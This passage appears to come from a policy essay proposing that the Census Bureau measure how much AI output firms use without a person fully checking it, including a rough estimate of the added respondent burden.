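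These problems would matter less if the index included a measure of delegation and if researchers could compare it with linked hiring records. The Census Bureau could start measuring delegation, with little burden on respondents, by asking firms that use AI how much of its output a person fully checks before use. The bureau's survey runs every two weeks and receives about 520,000 responses a year. If every respondent spent half a minute on the question, that would add up to about 4,300 hours, roughly what two people work in a year. The bureau would have to test the wording first, because managers may not know how often their staff skip the check.
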